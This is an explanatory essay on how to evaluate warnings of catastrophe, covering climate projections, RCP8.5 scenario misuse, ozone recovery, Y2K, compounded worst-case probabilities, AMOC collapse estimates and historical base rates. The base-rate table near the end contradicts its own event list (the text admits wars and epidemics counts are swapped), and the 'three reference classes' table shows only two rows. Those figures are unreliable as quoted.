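The larger figure is doubtful. By McKitrick's own test, the two measured trends are not significantly different. Hausfather and colleagues also note that Scenario B, unlike most of the projections, included volcanic eruptions. Removing the eruption from the measurements while leaving Hansen's eruptions in the model makes the comparison unfair. Still, the 21% is one estimate among several.

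The study describes its own limits. Dividing warming by forcing works only when forcing changes fairly steadily. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000 while the oceans, which respond slowly, keep warming, so the ratio is misleadingly high. The real forcing is also uncertain, mostly because nobody knows exactly how much sunlight aerosols (fine airborne particles) have reflected. The study covers only the global average temperature, so it doesn't test projections of drought, crop failure or anything else that would make warming a catastrophe.

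### Who answers for the assumptions

Separating errors in the physics from errors in the assumed emissions can become an excuse for the person who issued the warning. A climate model cannot predict how many power stations people will build, and it would be unfair to fault its physics for that. But the person issuing the warning usually chooses which emissions path to present to the public, and that choice is open to criticism. When Hansen called Scenario B plausible, he was making a claim about what people would do. Most of the projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. McKitrick thinks the IPCC's emissions ranges have been too high for decades, and he made the same complaint about RCP8.5, a path that researchers have since retired.

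The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., in a comment under Gavin Schmidt's article, agreed that there was no point in faulting Hansen for failing to foresee energy use, but objected that temperatures were outside the range of all three of Hansen's scenarios. He first made this objection in 2008, and by 2017 it no longer held, because Scenarios A and B had warmed more than the world and Scenario C had warmed less. Giving a range of scenarios is a fair way to handle behaviour that nobody can predict, provided the speaker passes on the whole range. A campaigner who quoted only Scenario A, in which forcing rose 97% too fast, would have presented a sound projection in a misleading way.

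### Sea level: a good total from wrong parts

Even a projection that closely matches the outcome needs checking, because its errors may have cancelled out. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues, published in *Earth's Future*. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the seas would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next thirty years, and satellites measured about 9. But the IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the rest of the projection must have been more than 1 centimetre too high. *Sea levels are rising as predicted* (2025) attributes the excess to an overestimate of thermal expansion, the swelling of seawater as it warms.

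Assumptions about emissions probably played a small part in this result. Oceans respond so slowly that emissions paths leading to very different sea levels in 2100 produce similar ones for the first few decades. The 1996 report's full range, as the IPCC's *Working Group I* later restated it, was a rise of 13 to 94 centimetres by the end of the century. A good match after thirty years is weak evidence of where in that range the rise will fall.

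The two errors may also stop cancelling out. Scientists in 1996 knew little about how warm water could destabilise the Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw. The rate of sea-level rise has doubled since satellites began to measure it. The IPCC's projection therefore understated the danger from ice, but this was hard to see because its total was accurate.

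### Averted, or never coming?

Sometimes the assumption about what people will do turns out wrong because they acted on the warning. The warning is then self-defeating, in that it helped make its own forecast false. Critics say the harm was never coming, and defenders say the warning averted it. The defenders' word isn't enough, because anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it.

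Several kinds of evidence can separate the two accounts. If measles returns only to the towns that stopped vaccinating, the vaccine was holding it back. Such comparisons need care, since the towns may differ in other ways, and an unvaccinated town may escape because its neighbours are immune. Where everyone acted, or nobody could act alone, researchers can look for damage that began before the remedy took effect. They can also model the world without the policy. This is another projection, with its own model error and assumption error, and it deserves more trust if the same model reproduces the world with the policy. Finally, the action must have been large enough and early enough to have made the difference.

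### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground destroys them. They drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which then attacks ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
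ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in a pair of reactions that release the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. The warning about ozone loss was conditional because the loss depended on how much CFC the world kept making.

For ten years, Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer rested mostly on laboratory chemistry and models, and estimates of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at around 16% in 1979 and at 2 to 4% in 1984. A sceptic in 1984 could reasonably have said that the danger was shrinking as the science improved. The next year, researchers from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces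 of icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold over Antarctica and speed up the destruction of ozone. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but the official estimates had badly understated how quickly and severely ozone could be lost in one place.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals, on 16 September 1987. Aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole to measure its chemistry, and they found ozone disappearing where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was abundant. This damage came before the treaty, so it is strong evidence against the claim that the harm was "never coming". *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) treats man-made chemicals as the primary cause of the hole.

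A comparison with countries that did nothing is impossible here. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that kept using them would have had much the same ozone layer overhead as one that had stopped, and every country ratified the treaty anyway. A partial substitute is the treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), citing the study, reports that about 3.6% now escapes and that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, despite earlier projections of a decline. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven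 years. Emissions grew where the rules didn't apply, which makes it harder to argue that industry would have given up these chemicals without the treaty.

To estimate what the treaty prevented, researchers have simulated what they call the "world avoided". In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues modelled a world that never regulated the chemicals and produced 3% more of them every year. By 2020 it had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Growth of 3% a year adds up to a great deal over that time. From 1987 to 2065 it multiplies production by

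1.03⁷⁸ ≈ 10

The 67% is therefore a projection from a baseline scenario, which assumes no further policy against the danger. People who saw skin cancers multiply would have been unlikely to let production grow tenfold. They would more likely have acted later and at greater cost, so the treaty probably prevented a loss of less than two-thirds of the world's ozone.

Comparisons over shorter periods depend less on such guesses. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, reported a more cautious comparison by Newman. He estimated that the 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles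 (about 10 to 20%) larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak level of 2000. This comparison involves no assumption about growth, and it leaves out everything the treaty had prevented before 2000.

The recovery is also a test. If chlorine caused the damage, ozone should return as chlorine declines. The return should be slow because CFCs last for decades. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Yet the level of these substances above Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared, the World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. To separate the effect of this decline from that of the weather, Wang and colleagues worked out the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that falling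 chlorine should produce. They found that pattern in the satellite measurements since 2005.

A single year is weak evidence for or against the projected recovery of the ozone layer. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds trapped cold air over the pole. NOAA still expects the layer to recover later this century. The 2022 international assessment projected recovery around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world, if countries keep their current policies. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

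The evidence fits the view that the treaty averted an ozone disaster much better than the view that no disaster was coming. A hole in the ozone layer had already opened, measurements from aircraft showed chlorine destroying ozone inside it, and the layer has been recovering as the chemicals restricted by the treaty decline. The size of the disaster is much less certain.

### The year-2000 bug

The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or delivery dates. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

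The fault was real. Programmers found it in many systems, and some errors slipped through. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. This time, some countries had done much less than others. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared late or lightly by American standards, and they too had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had therefore been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

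That comparison favours "never coming", but less strongly than it first appears. The countries that prepared lightly often ran software that American companies had already corrected, much like the unvaccinated town with immune neighbours, and some of them relied less on computers. Failures are also easier to repair when most of the world's systems are working and programmers are free to help. There is also no good equivalent of the "world avoided" studies, because nobody has a tested model of how failures in payrolls, banks and power grids would have spread.

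The evidence supports the claim that, without repairs, many systems would have produced wrong results, some of them costly or dangerous. Both sides claimed more than this. Predictions that civilisation would break down went well beyond anything programmers had found. The quiet New Year can't show whether a much smaller effort would have been enough.

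## Reading ranges and worst-case scenarios

Someone who looks up how much the world will warm by the end of this century may find "1.6 to 3.3°C", "2.2 to 3.9°C" and "3.2 to 5.4°C". Climate scientists arrived at these ranges in different ways, and each leaves out something that a reader could easily assume it covers.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the seven emissions paths that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC report through the same simple climate model. The middle result for warming in 2100 ranged from 1.6 to 3.3°C across the paths. Nobody has given the paths probabilities, so the midpoint of the range is not a best guess, and the chance of staying below the top is unknown. The range also leaves out uncertainty about how strongly the climate will respond, because it includes only the middle result for each path.

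The range of 2.2 to 3.9°C measures that uncertainty for only one path, called Medium, in which governments keep the climate policies they had in 2025. Hausfather ran this path through 841 versions of the model with different settings for the climate's response, and 90% of the results fell inside the range, with 2.9°C in the middle. This is a true probability range, but the 90% applies only if governments neither abandon nor strengthen those policies.

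The range of 3.2 to 5.4°C comes from the IPCC's 2013 report and shows how much the results of separately built climate models differed for one very high emissions path. Modelling centres borrow equations from each other and check their models against the same records, so the models can all contain the same mistake. The IPCC allowed for this by calling the range only "likely", meaning at least 66% probable, although the range covered about 90% of the models' results.

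To get one overall probability of, say, 4°C of warming, a reader would have to combine the paths:

P(4°C) = the sum, over all paths, of P(path) × P(4°C if the world follows that path)

Hausfather puts the chance of 4°C by 2100 at about 3% on the Medium path. On the High path it must be more than 5%, because the 90% range for that path runs up to 4.4°C. Combining these into a single probability requires knowing how likely each path is. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who designed the paths, declined to estimate this in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) because the estimates would rest on subjective judgements that researchers do not share. Anyone who quotes a single probability for 4°C has made those judgements and should say what they were.

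### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The best-known case of confusing a scenario with a forecast is RCP8.5, the path behind the range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. In 2007 the IPCC wanted a few emissions paths that would span those already published. Working out the population, wealth and energy use behind each path would have delayed the climate modellers, so the researchers fixed four levels of forcing for 2100 and left the social and economic explanations for later (Gavin Schmidt, *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, 2026).

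Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) described the highest of the four, which reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, as a baseline scenario and the upper bound of the set. In it, coal use rises about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, place it at around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available at the time, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the published paths without climate policy had lower emissions. This doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening, because researchers publish the paths they find useful to study, which need not be a fair sample of possible futures.

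A path like this looked less strange in 2011 than it does now. Global emissions had grown by 30% in ten years and coal use by nearly 50%, according to Carbon Brief's *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* (2026). Clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

RCP8.5 was a worst-case scenario, chosen because it lay at the bad end of what researchers thought plausible. But it was the only one of the four paths built without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to show a future without such policy had to use it, and many called it "business as usual". Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, adds that it produced the most striking results, which appealed to journal editors and reporters. It accounted for more than half of the references to these four paths in the American government's 2018 climate assessment, and for nearly 60%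 in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice. Researchers often compared it with RCP4.5 and presented the difference as the benefit of climate policy. The designers had warned against this because each path came from a different model with its own assumptions about population and the economy.

In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) examined 200 no-policy scenarios from 14 energy models. The world produced about 150 exajoules of energy from coal in 2016, and the scenarios projected between 200 and 1,760 exajoules a year by 2100. Even the lowest projection was a third higher than 2016 production. A reader who saw 14 models agree that coal production would rise might have taken that as strong evidence.

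The agreement came largely from one theory, published in 1997, that mining companies learn as they dig, making ever poorer deposits worth extracting. If that continues for a century, almost all the coal in the ground becomes usable fuel. Nobody had tested the theory against data. Estimates of oil and gas covered a shorter period, so when those fuels ran short, the models replaced them with coal, even converting it into liquid fuel for vehicles. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a priority for research.

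Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2020. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and to label it as unlikely. On 7 April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues published the new paths and wrote that emissions as high as those of RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the arrival of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

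In May President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Carbon Brief points out that the IPCC neither made nor retired the scenario in question, RCP8.5. People who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" were treating a scenario as a forecast, and that forecast was wrong. Over the past decade emissions have stayed closer to RCP4.5.

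### Was it ever plausible?

The words "have become implausible" led to a dispute over whether RCP8.5 had ever been plausible. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke compares the scenario's defenders to a father who sees his son grow a foot in four years, projects that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, and credits a balanced diet when he stops at six foot two, though he was never going to reach nine feet. Pielke argues that a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when researchers build it, which is also the right test for a warning.

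By that test, Pielke finds three assumptions that failed from the start. The scenario needed about five times the world's proven coal reserves, a large industry turning coal into liquid fuel, and solar power costs that fell more slowly than they had over the previous fifty years. Pielke also notes that the models behind the other three paths could not reach 8.5 watts per square metre whatever their users assumed.

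This is a strong case, but it doesn't quite show that the scenario was implausible in 2011. Proven reserves are the deposits that companies can profitably mine at today's prices, and they can grow when prices rise or methods improve. The new High path also uses more fossil fuel than the estimated reserves, as its designers acknowledge, though less than the total thought to be in the ground. Two of those designers remember the old scenario differently from Pielke. Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that it had "never been a likely outcome", and Chris Smith said that in 2010 it "wasn't an implausible future". Both can be right, because their team counts a path as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, which would include an unlikely future with a one-in-fifty chance.

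Hausfather, Peters and Forster accept part of each story. They agree that RCP8.5 was never where the world was heading, and they estimate how much of the improvement is real. The difference between RCP8.5 and the new Medium path is about 1.7°C of warming by 2100. But the average of the baseline scenarios in the IPCC's database was about 3.5°C, and in May 2026 the Medium path stood at 2.8°C. Progress on policy and technology therefore comes to

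3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

The remaining 1°C was never progress, because it came from treating a high-end path as the expected one.

The 0.7°C depends on the 3.5°C, which nobody can observe. If the baseline scenarios relied too heavily on coal, as Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found, their average was too high and the real progress is smaller. But the database dates from 2022, so some of its baselines already include the cheaper clean energy of the 2010s, which makes progress look smaller than it was. The average also has no clear meaning as a probability. Pielke (2025), in *The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past*, quotes a paper in which Ida Sognnaes and Peters himself warn that statistics from such databases may reflect the quirks of particular models. Two estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement give the 3.5°C average some support, one of 3.5°C from the International Energy Agency and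 one of 3.6°C from Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows governments' policies.

Pielke also disagrees with Hausfather's group about how much of the progress to credit to policy. Pielke thinks cheap solar power continued a trend that the scenario should have included. Hausfather, Peters and Forster reply that governments drove much of that trend, through American research in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan, and later investment in China. If they are right, a baseline without climate policy should have assumed slower progress in solar than actually occurred, but not as slow as RCP8.5 assumed.

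An exaggerated worst case can frighten the public, and it can also make governments' progress look greater than it was. At the United Nations climate conference in Belém in November 2025, countries congratulated themselves on lowering expected warming from more than 4°C "according to some projections" to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that a good part of a drop measured from above 4°C never happened.

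It is harder to settle how much research RCP8.5 spoiled. Pielke and Justin Ritchie called its misuse one of this century's worst failures of scientific integrity. A reply in *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls that charge "wildly off base". Schmidt defends several uses of the scenario. For example, modellers need simulations that reach 4°C of warming to describe a world that hot, and in the IPCC's last report only the highest path supplied enough of them. How the models reached 4°C hardly matters for this purpose. Schmidt grants that banks and consultants have treated such paths as real predictions. Retiring RCP8.5 therefore doesn't invalidate a study of what 4°C of warming does to a glacier, but it does invalidate an estimate, based on that scenario, of the flood damage a city should expect under present policies.

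### The paths that replaced it

Hausfather, Peters and Forster worked with provisional versions of the new paths. The final ones came out on 1 September 2026, and Hausfather recalculated the warming:

| | Provisional, May 2026 | Final, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, warming in 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1 to 3.7) | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Medium, chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 | About 2% | About 3% |
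| High, warming in 2100 | 3.3°C (2.5 to 4.4) | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |

The final figure for Medium lowers the estimate of progress from 0.7 to 0.6°C, although Hausfather still gives it as around 0.7. The uncertainty about the baseline is much larger than this 0.1°C difference. Total carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels on the Medium path fell by 18% between the two versions, according to figures in *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026). The estimated warming still rose slightly, so something else must have offset the fall, perhaps other gases or the climate model's settings.

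A reader could still misuse these numbers as RCP8.5 was misused. The designers say that Medium is not a "most likely" path and that High, in which governments roll back their current policies, is not business as usual. All seven paths also leave out the harm climate change would do to economies, which matters most on the hottest paths. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that the future may fall outside the set.

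Ending a projection at 2100 can make the danger look smaller. On the Medium path, the chance of passing 4°C rises from about 3% in 2100 to about 25% in 2150, and on the High path it reaches about 60%. Some old warnings about damage may also still hold even if temperatures rise less than expected, because the IPCC's most recent assessment raised its estimate of the risks at any given level of warming. A rise of 3°C now looks more harmful than it did when researchers expected 4°C.

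### Stacking one-in-ten assumptions

Worst cases usually combine several unfavourable assumptions. Suppose an engineer wants to know how high the sea could rise at a harbour. To be careful, the engineer chooses high emissions, a climate that responds strongly to them and ice that melts quickly, each at a level with only a one-in-ten chance of being reached. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them turn out that badly is

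0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Each choice looks like ordinary caution. A town council that reads "we used 90th-percentile values throughout" will probably suppose that the result has a one-in-ten chance.

The multiplication is only right if the assumptions are independent. Suppose each bad value raises the chance of the next to one in two, perhaps because the same warm water that heats the air also melts the ice. The chance of all three is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one in 40. If the three always occur together, it is one in ten. Pielke's three objections to RCP8.5 are linked in this way. A world that burns coal on that scale needs solar power to stay expensive, so multiplying the chance of a coal boom by the chance of stagnant solar technology doesn't give the scenario's probability.

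When conditions depend on each other, their combination can also be less likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Some researchers combined the emissions of RCP8.5 with SSP3, a scenario of a poor, divided world that would struggle to cope with the heat. The developers of these social scenarios had flagged that pairing as implausible, because only a narrow set of circumstances led to such high emissions in their models. Pielke counts dozens of published studies that nevertheless use it.

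There is a further complication, and it works in the engineer's favour. The sea can reach the same height by other routes, such as moderate emissions with very fast melting. Suppose that the three influences simply add up, that they are independent and equally variable, and that each follows a bell curve. A one-in-ten value lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The three together come to 3.84, but the standard deviation of the total is only √3, or about 1.73, because highs in one influence often meet lows in another. The engineer's sea level is therefore

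3.84 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 2.22

standard deviations above average, and a bell curve goes beyond that about 1.3% of the time. The exact story has a chance of one in a thousand, but an outcome at least as bad has a chance of about one in 76.

Schmidt makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Severe impacts can follow from lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if warming soils and forests release more carbon. So evidence against the coal boom in RCP8.5 is weaker evidence against 4°C of warming than against the boom itself. But a speaker who relies on another route to 4°C should describe that route and give its probability, instead of continuing to use RCP8.5 because it reaches that temperature.

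Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, wrote that people would have to be "incredibly stupid and incredibly unlucky" to reach the worst cases. The stupidity would be high emissions, and the bad luck would be a climate that is very sensitive to them. These two are close to independent, since the climate's sensitivity doesn't depend on political decisions, so it is reasonable here to multiply their probabilities.

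### If the model is wrong

All of these calculations take the model for granted. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for a mistake in it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

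where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Scientists usually report P(X|A), but people who have to act on the estimate need P(X).

Allowing for errors in reasoning can greatly increase a very small probability estimate. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one-in-a-million risk, which is a thousand times the physicists' figure. When a warning gives a high probability, allowing for model error usually lowers it.

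In July 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen published an estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of the century if emissions continued as they were, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. The IPCC had called such a collapse "very unlikely" in 2007. *The Guardian* reported that the Gulf Stream could collapse "as early as 2025". That date was the start of the range, but it was a poor guide to the finding because the Ditlevsens' figures implied only about a 2.5% chance of a collapse that soon.

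Their method relies on the fact that a system nearing a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Instruments have measured the current continuously only since 2004, which is too short a period to show this, so the Ditlevsens used records of sea surface temperature south of Greenland, which go back to 1870, as a substitute. They found the expected changes. They then assumed that the circulation was approaching a tipping point of a standard mathematical type at a steady rate, and calculated when the circulation would reach it.

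The date thus depends on at least three assumptions: that the temperatures track the current, that the tipping point exists and has the assumed form, and that the approach is steady. If a reader thinks each has a 60% chance of being right and treats them as independent, all three hold with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. That is one possible value for P(A). P(X|A), the chance of a collapse by 2095 if the method is sound, is about 97.5%. For P(X|not A) the reader has to turn to other evidence. Taking 5%, in line with the IPCC's "very unlikely", gives these results:

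| Chance that the method is sound | Chance of collapse by 2095 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 22% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% |

When the reader's trust in the method rises or falls by one percentage point, the answer rises or falls by almost as much. The published range doesn't account for that trust, because it only gives probabilities within one model.

Later work gives reasons to put P(A) low. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested this kind of forecast using other temperature records and other indirect measures of the current. The predicted date ranged from 2050 to 8065 depending on which they used, and they concluded that the historical data are too uncertain to support a date. Jonathan Baker of the British Met Office and colleagues reported in 2025 that the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely in any of 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. However,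 their result is a range across models, and some oceanographers suspect that the models share a bias towards a stable current.

For the same reason, the 5% for P(X|not A) may be too low. If the temperatures south of Greenland turn out to be a bad guide to the current, the Ditlevsens' date loses its basis, but the current is no less likely to collapse. Schmidt, who in 2019 dismissed the sudden freeze of disaster films, listed the same circulation among the possible "surprises in the greenhouse". A warning of a substantial but uncertain risk this century fits the evidence, but a 97.5% probability of collapse by 2095 implies far more certainty than the method can provide.

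### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

Worst cases are easy to misuse, but Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers should still study them. They called the possibility that climate change could end in worldwide collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". Davidson and Kemp later extended the argument in *Climate catastrophe*. Much as Risbey separated "alarmist" from "alarming", they separate "doomists", who think catastrophe is unavoidable, from "risk realists", who think it can be prevented. They argue that critics wrongly treat the two as one group.

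Their best argument is that the usual models leave out the possibility of collapse. The most influential economic model of climate damage, built by William Nordhaus, cannot produce a permanent collapse because it assumes that workers keep their jobs and become steadily more productive whatever happens to the climate. A hundred models with that assumption would all show no collapse, but their results would not be evidence about how likely one is.

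Davidson and Kemp make a similar complaint about low estimates from philosophers. Ord, the co-author of the formula, has put the chance that climate change directly causes extinction or collapse at about one in a thousand. They object that he answered a narrower question, whether any land would remain habitable, and passed over wars, failed states and other knock-on effects. Ord's formula shows how much that could matter. If there is a 10% chance that the omission is serious, and the risk is then 2%, the total is

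0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

or about three times the original estimate. The 10% and the 2% are illustrations, and Davidson and Kemp offer no figures of their own to replace them.

Matthew Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that researchers could hardly be neglecting extreme scenarios when they were publishing about 20 studies a day based on RCP8.5 or its successor. Pielke's *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* sets out the reply at length. The count shows that extreme emissions receive plenty of attention, but extreme consequences may still be neglected, because a study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 need not examine whether governments would survive a run of bad harvests. Someone could accept that RCP8.5 was overused and still think that too few people study collapse at 3°C.

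The two groups also disagreed about how much warming the world was on track for by 2100. Kemp and colleagues put it at 2.1 to 3.9°C. Pielke objected that this range came from emissions data ending in 2015, and that newer data gave an upper estimate of 2.9°C. On the final Medium path, 2.9°C is the middle estimate and 3.9°C is the top of the 90% range. So 3.9°C was less outdated than it seemed, and the two sides may have been quoting different kinds of range.

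Kemp and colleagues added that worst cases can spur people to act, as research on nuclear winter did in the 1980s. Pielke cited the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration used the idea of nuclear winter to justify building more weapons.

They also argued about a sum. In Pielke's account, Kemp and colleagues illustrated a chain of disasters with five risks of 1% each and added them to get a 5% chance of catastrophe. Pielke called this a simple mistake and multiplied them, which gives one in ten billion. Each calculation answers a different question. If any one of the five events would be enough to cause the catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance is

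1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

so adding them is nearly right. If all five must happen and they are independent, Pielke's figure is correct. But in a chain of disasters each event makes the next more likely, as when a failed harvest leads to a food riot and the riot brings down a government. Suppose the first event has a 1% chance and each later one has an even chance once the one before it has happened. The probability of all five is then

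0.01 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,600. This is 80 times smaller than the figure Pielke attributes to Kemp and colleagues, and about six million times larger than Pielke's own.

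## How often catastrophes of the kind have happened

Counting how often comparable disasters have happened gives a firmer starting point than the five 1% risks in the "Climate Endgame" dispute, which were illustrations that nobody could check against past events. It is best to count before hearing the warning's argument, because each detail added to a vivid story makes the outcome feel more likely, even though it makes that exact story less probable. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt says that most competitive forecasters begin with such a count.

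### Steinhardt's count

Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. This gave 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Steinhardt classed 17 of them as sudden and severe, meaning that they killed at least 1% in less than ten years. These ranged from China's wars of unification in the third century BC to the Second World War, and the Black Death killed the largest share, 27%.

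Older records probably miss a good many events. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, which works out at about 2% a year:

| Cause | Events since 1500 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | 6 | 1.1% |
| Epidemic | 3 | 0.6% |
| War | 2 | 0.4% |
| All | 11 | 2.1% |

These rates are based on Steinhardt's list of 17 events, which includes four wars and five epidemics. The two numbers are swapped in the accompanying text.

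Many of the death tolls are guesses, and a different guess can move an event across the 1% line. For example, the higher estimates for China's famine of 1959 to 1961 would add a twelfth event. The causes also overlap. According to the leading theory of the Black Death, a changing climate drove infected rodents towards towns where famine had already weakened people. A reader checking a warning about climate change will therefore find no row for climate, because its victims are counted under famine, epidemic and war.

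There are few worse disasters to count. Steinhardt found that an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare, which puts the chance of a disaster killing 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% in 25 years. Only the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian killed that many. Two events in two thousand years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half of Steinhardt's figure.

Steinhardt also argues that a technology's newness alone doesn't justify rating its risk far above the base rate, because none of the many technologies people have invented has caused a catastrophe on this scale. A better reason for concern is that a technology resembles the things that have caused them, such as organisms that multiply in victims with no defences, or large groups of people organised to fight. An engineered virus does, unlike most inventions. This is a useful check on warnings that rely on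 novelty alone, but it depends on how one classifies the deaths. Steinhardt counts the world wars as war rather than technology, although artillery and bombers did much of the killing. Counting every invention also makes the record look safer than counting only powerful weapons would.

### From a yearly rate to a century

Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens at least once over a whole period. If the chance is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance over T years is

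1 − (1 − p)^T

A risk of 1% a year therefore comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a century. Calling the risk for the century 1% leaves out the other 99 years. Multiplying 1% by 100 to get 100% overstates the risk, because it counts a century with two disasters twice. Multiplying is close enough only when the result is small, as with Steinhardt's 5% in 25 years.

Some people object that an event without precedent has no meaningful probability, and then put it at 50%. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was given this answer about total nuclear war in the next hundred years. He suggests asking such people several questions at once. Anyone who also answers 50% for the next fifty years implies that there is no chance of a first war in the fifty years after that. If the yearly risk is constant, a 50% risk over a century means a risk of about 29% over the first fifty years.

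The formula also assumes that p is known. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The chance over a century is then the average of 9.5% and 85%, or about 47%, compared with 63% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. So a speaker who is unsure of the yearly figure and compounds a best guess will overstate the risk over a long period.

### One warning, three reference classes

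Suppose someone warns that a war will kill at least 1% of the world's population, now more than 80 million people, within 25 years. Steinhardt's list supports at least three starting points, depending on the reference class, the set of comparable cases from which the base rate comes:

| Reference class | Wars that killed 1% within ten years | Rate per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
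| Since 230 BC | 4 in about 2,255 years | 0.18% | 4% |
| Since 1500 | 2 in 526 years | 0.38% | 9% |
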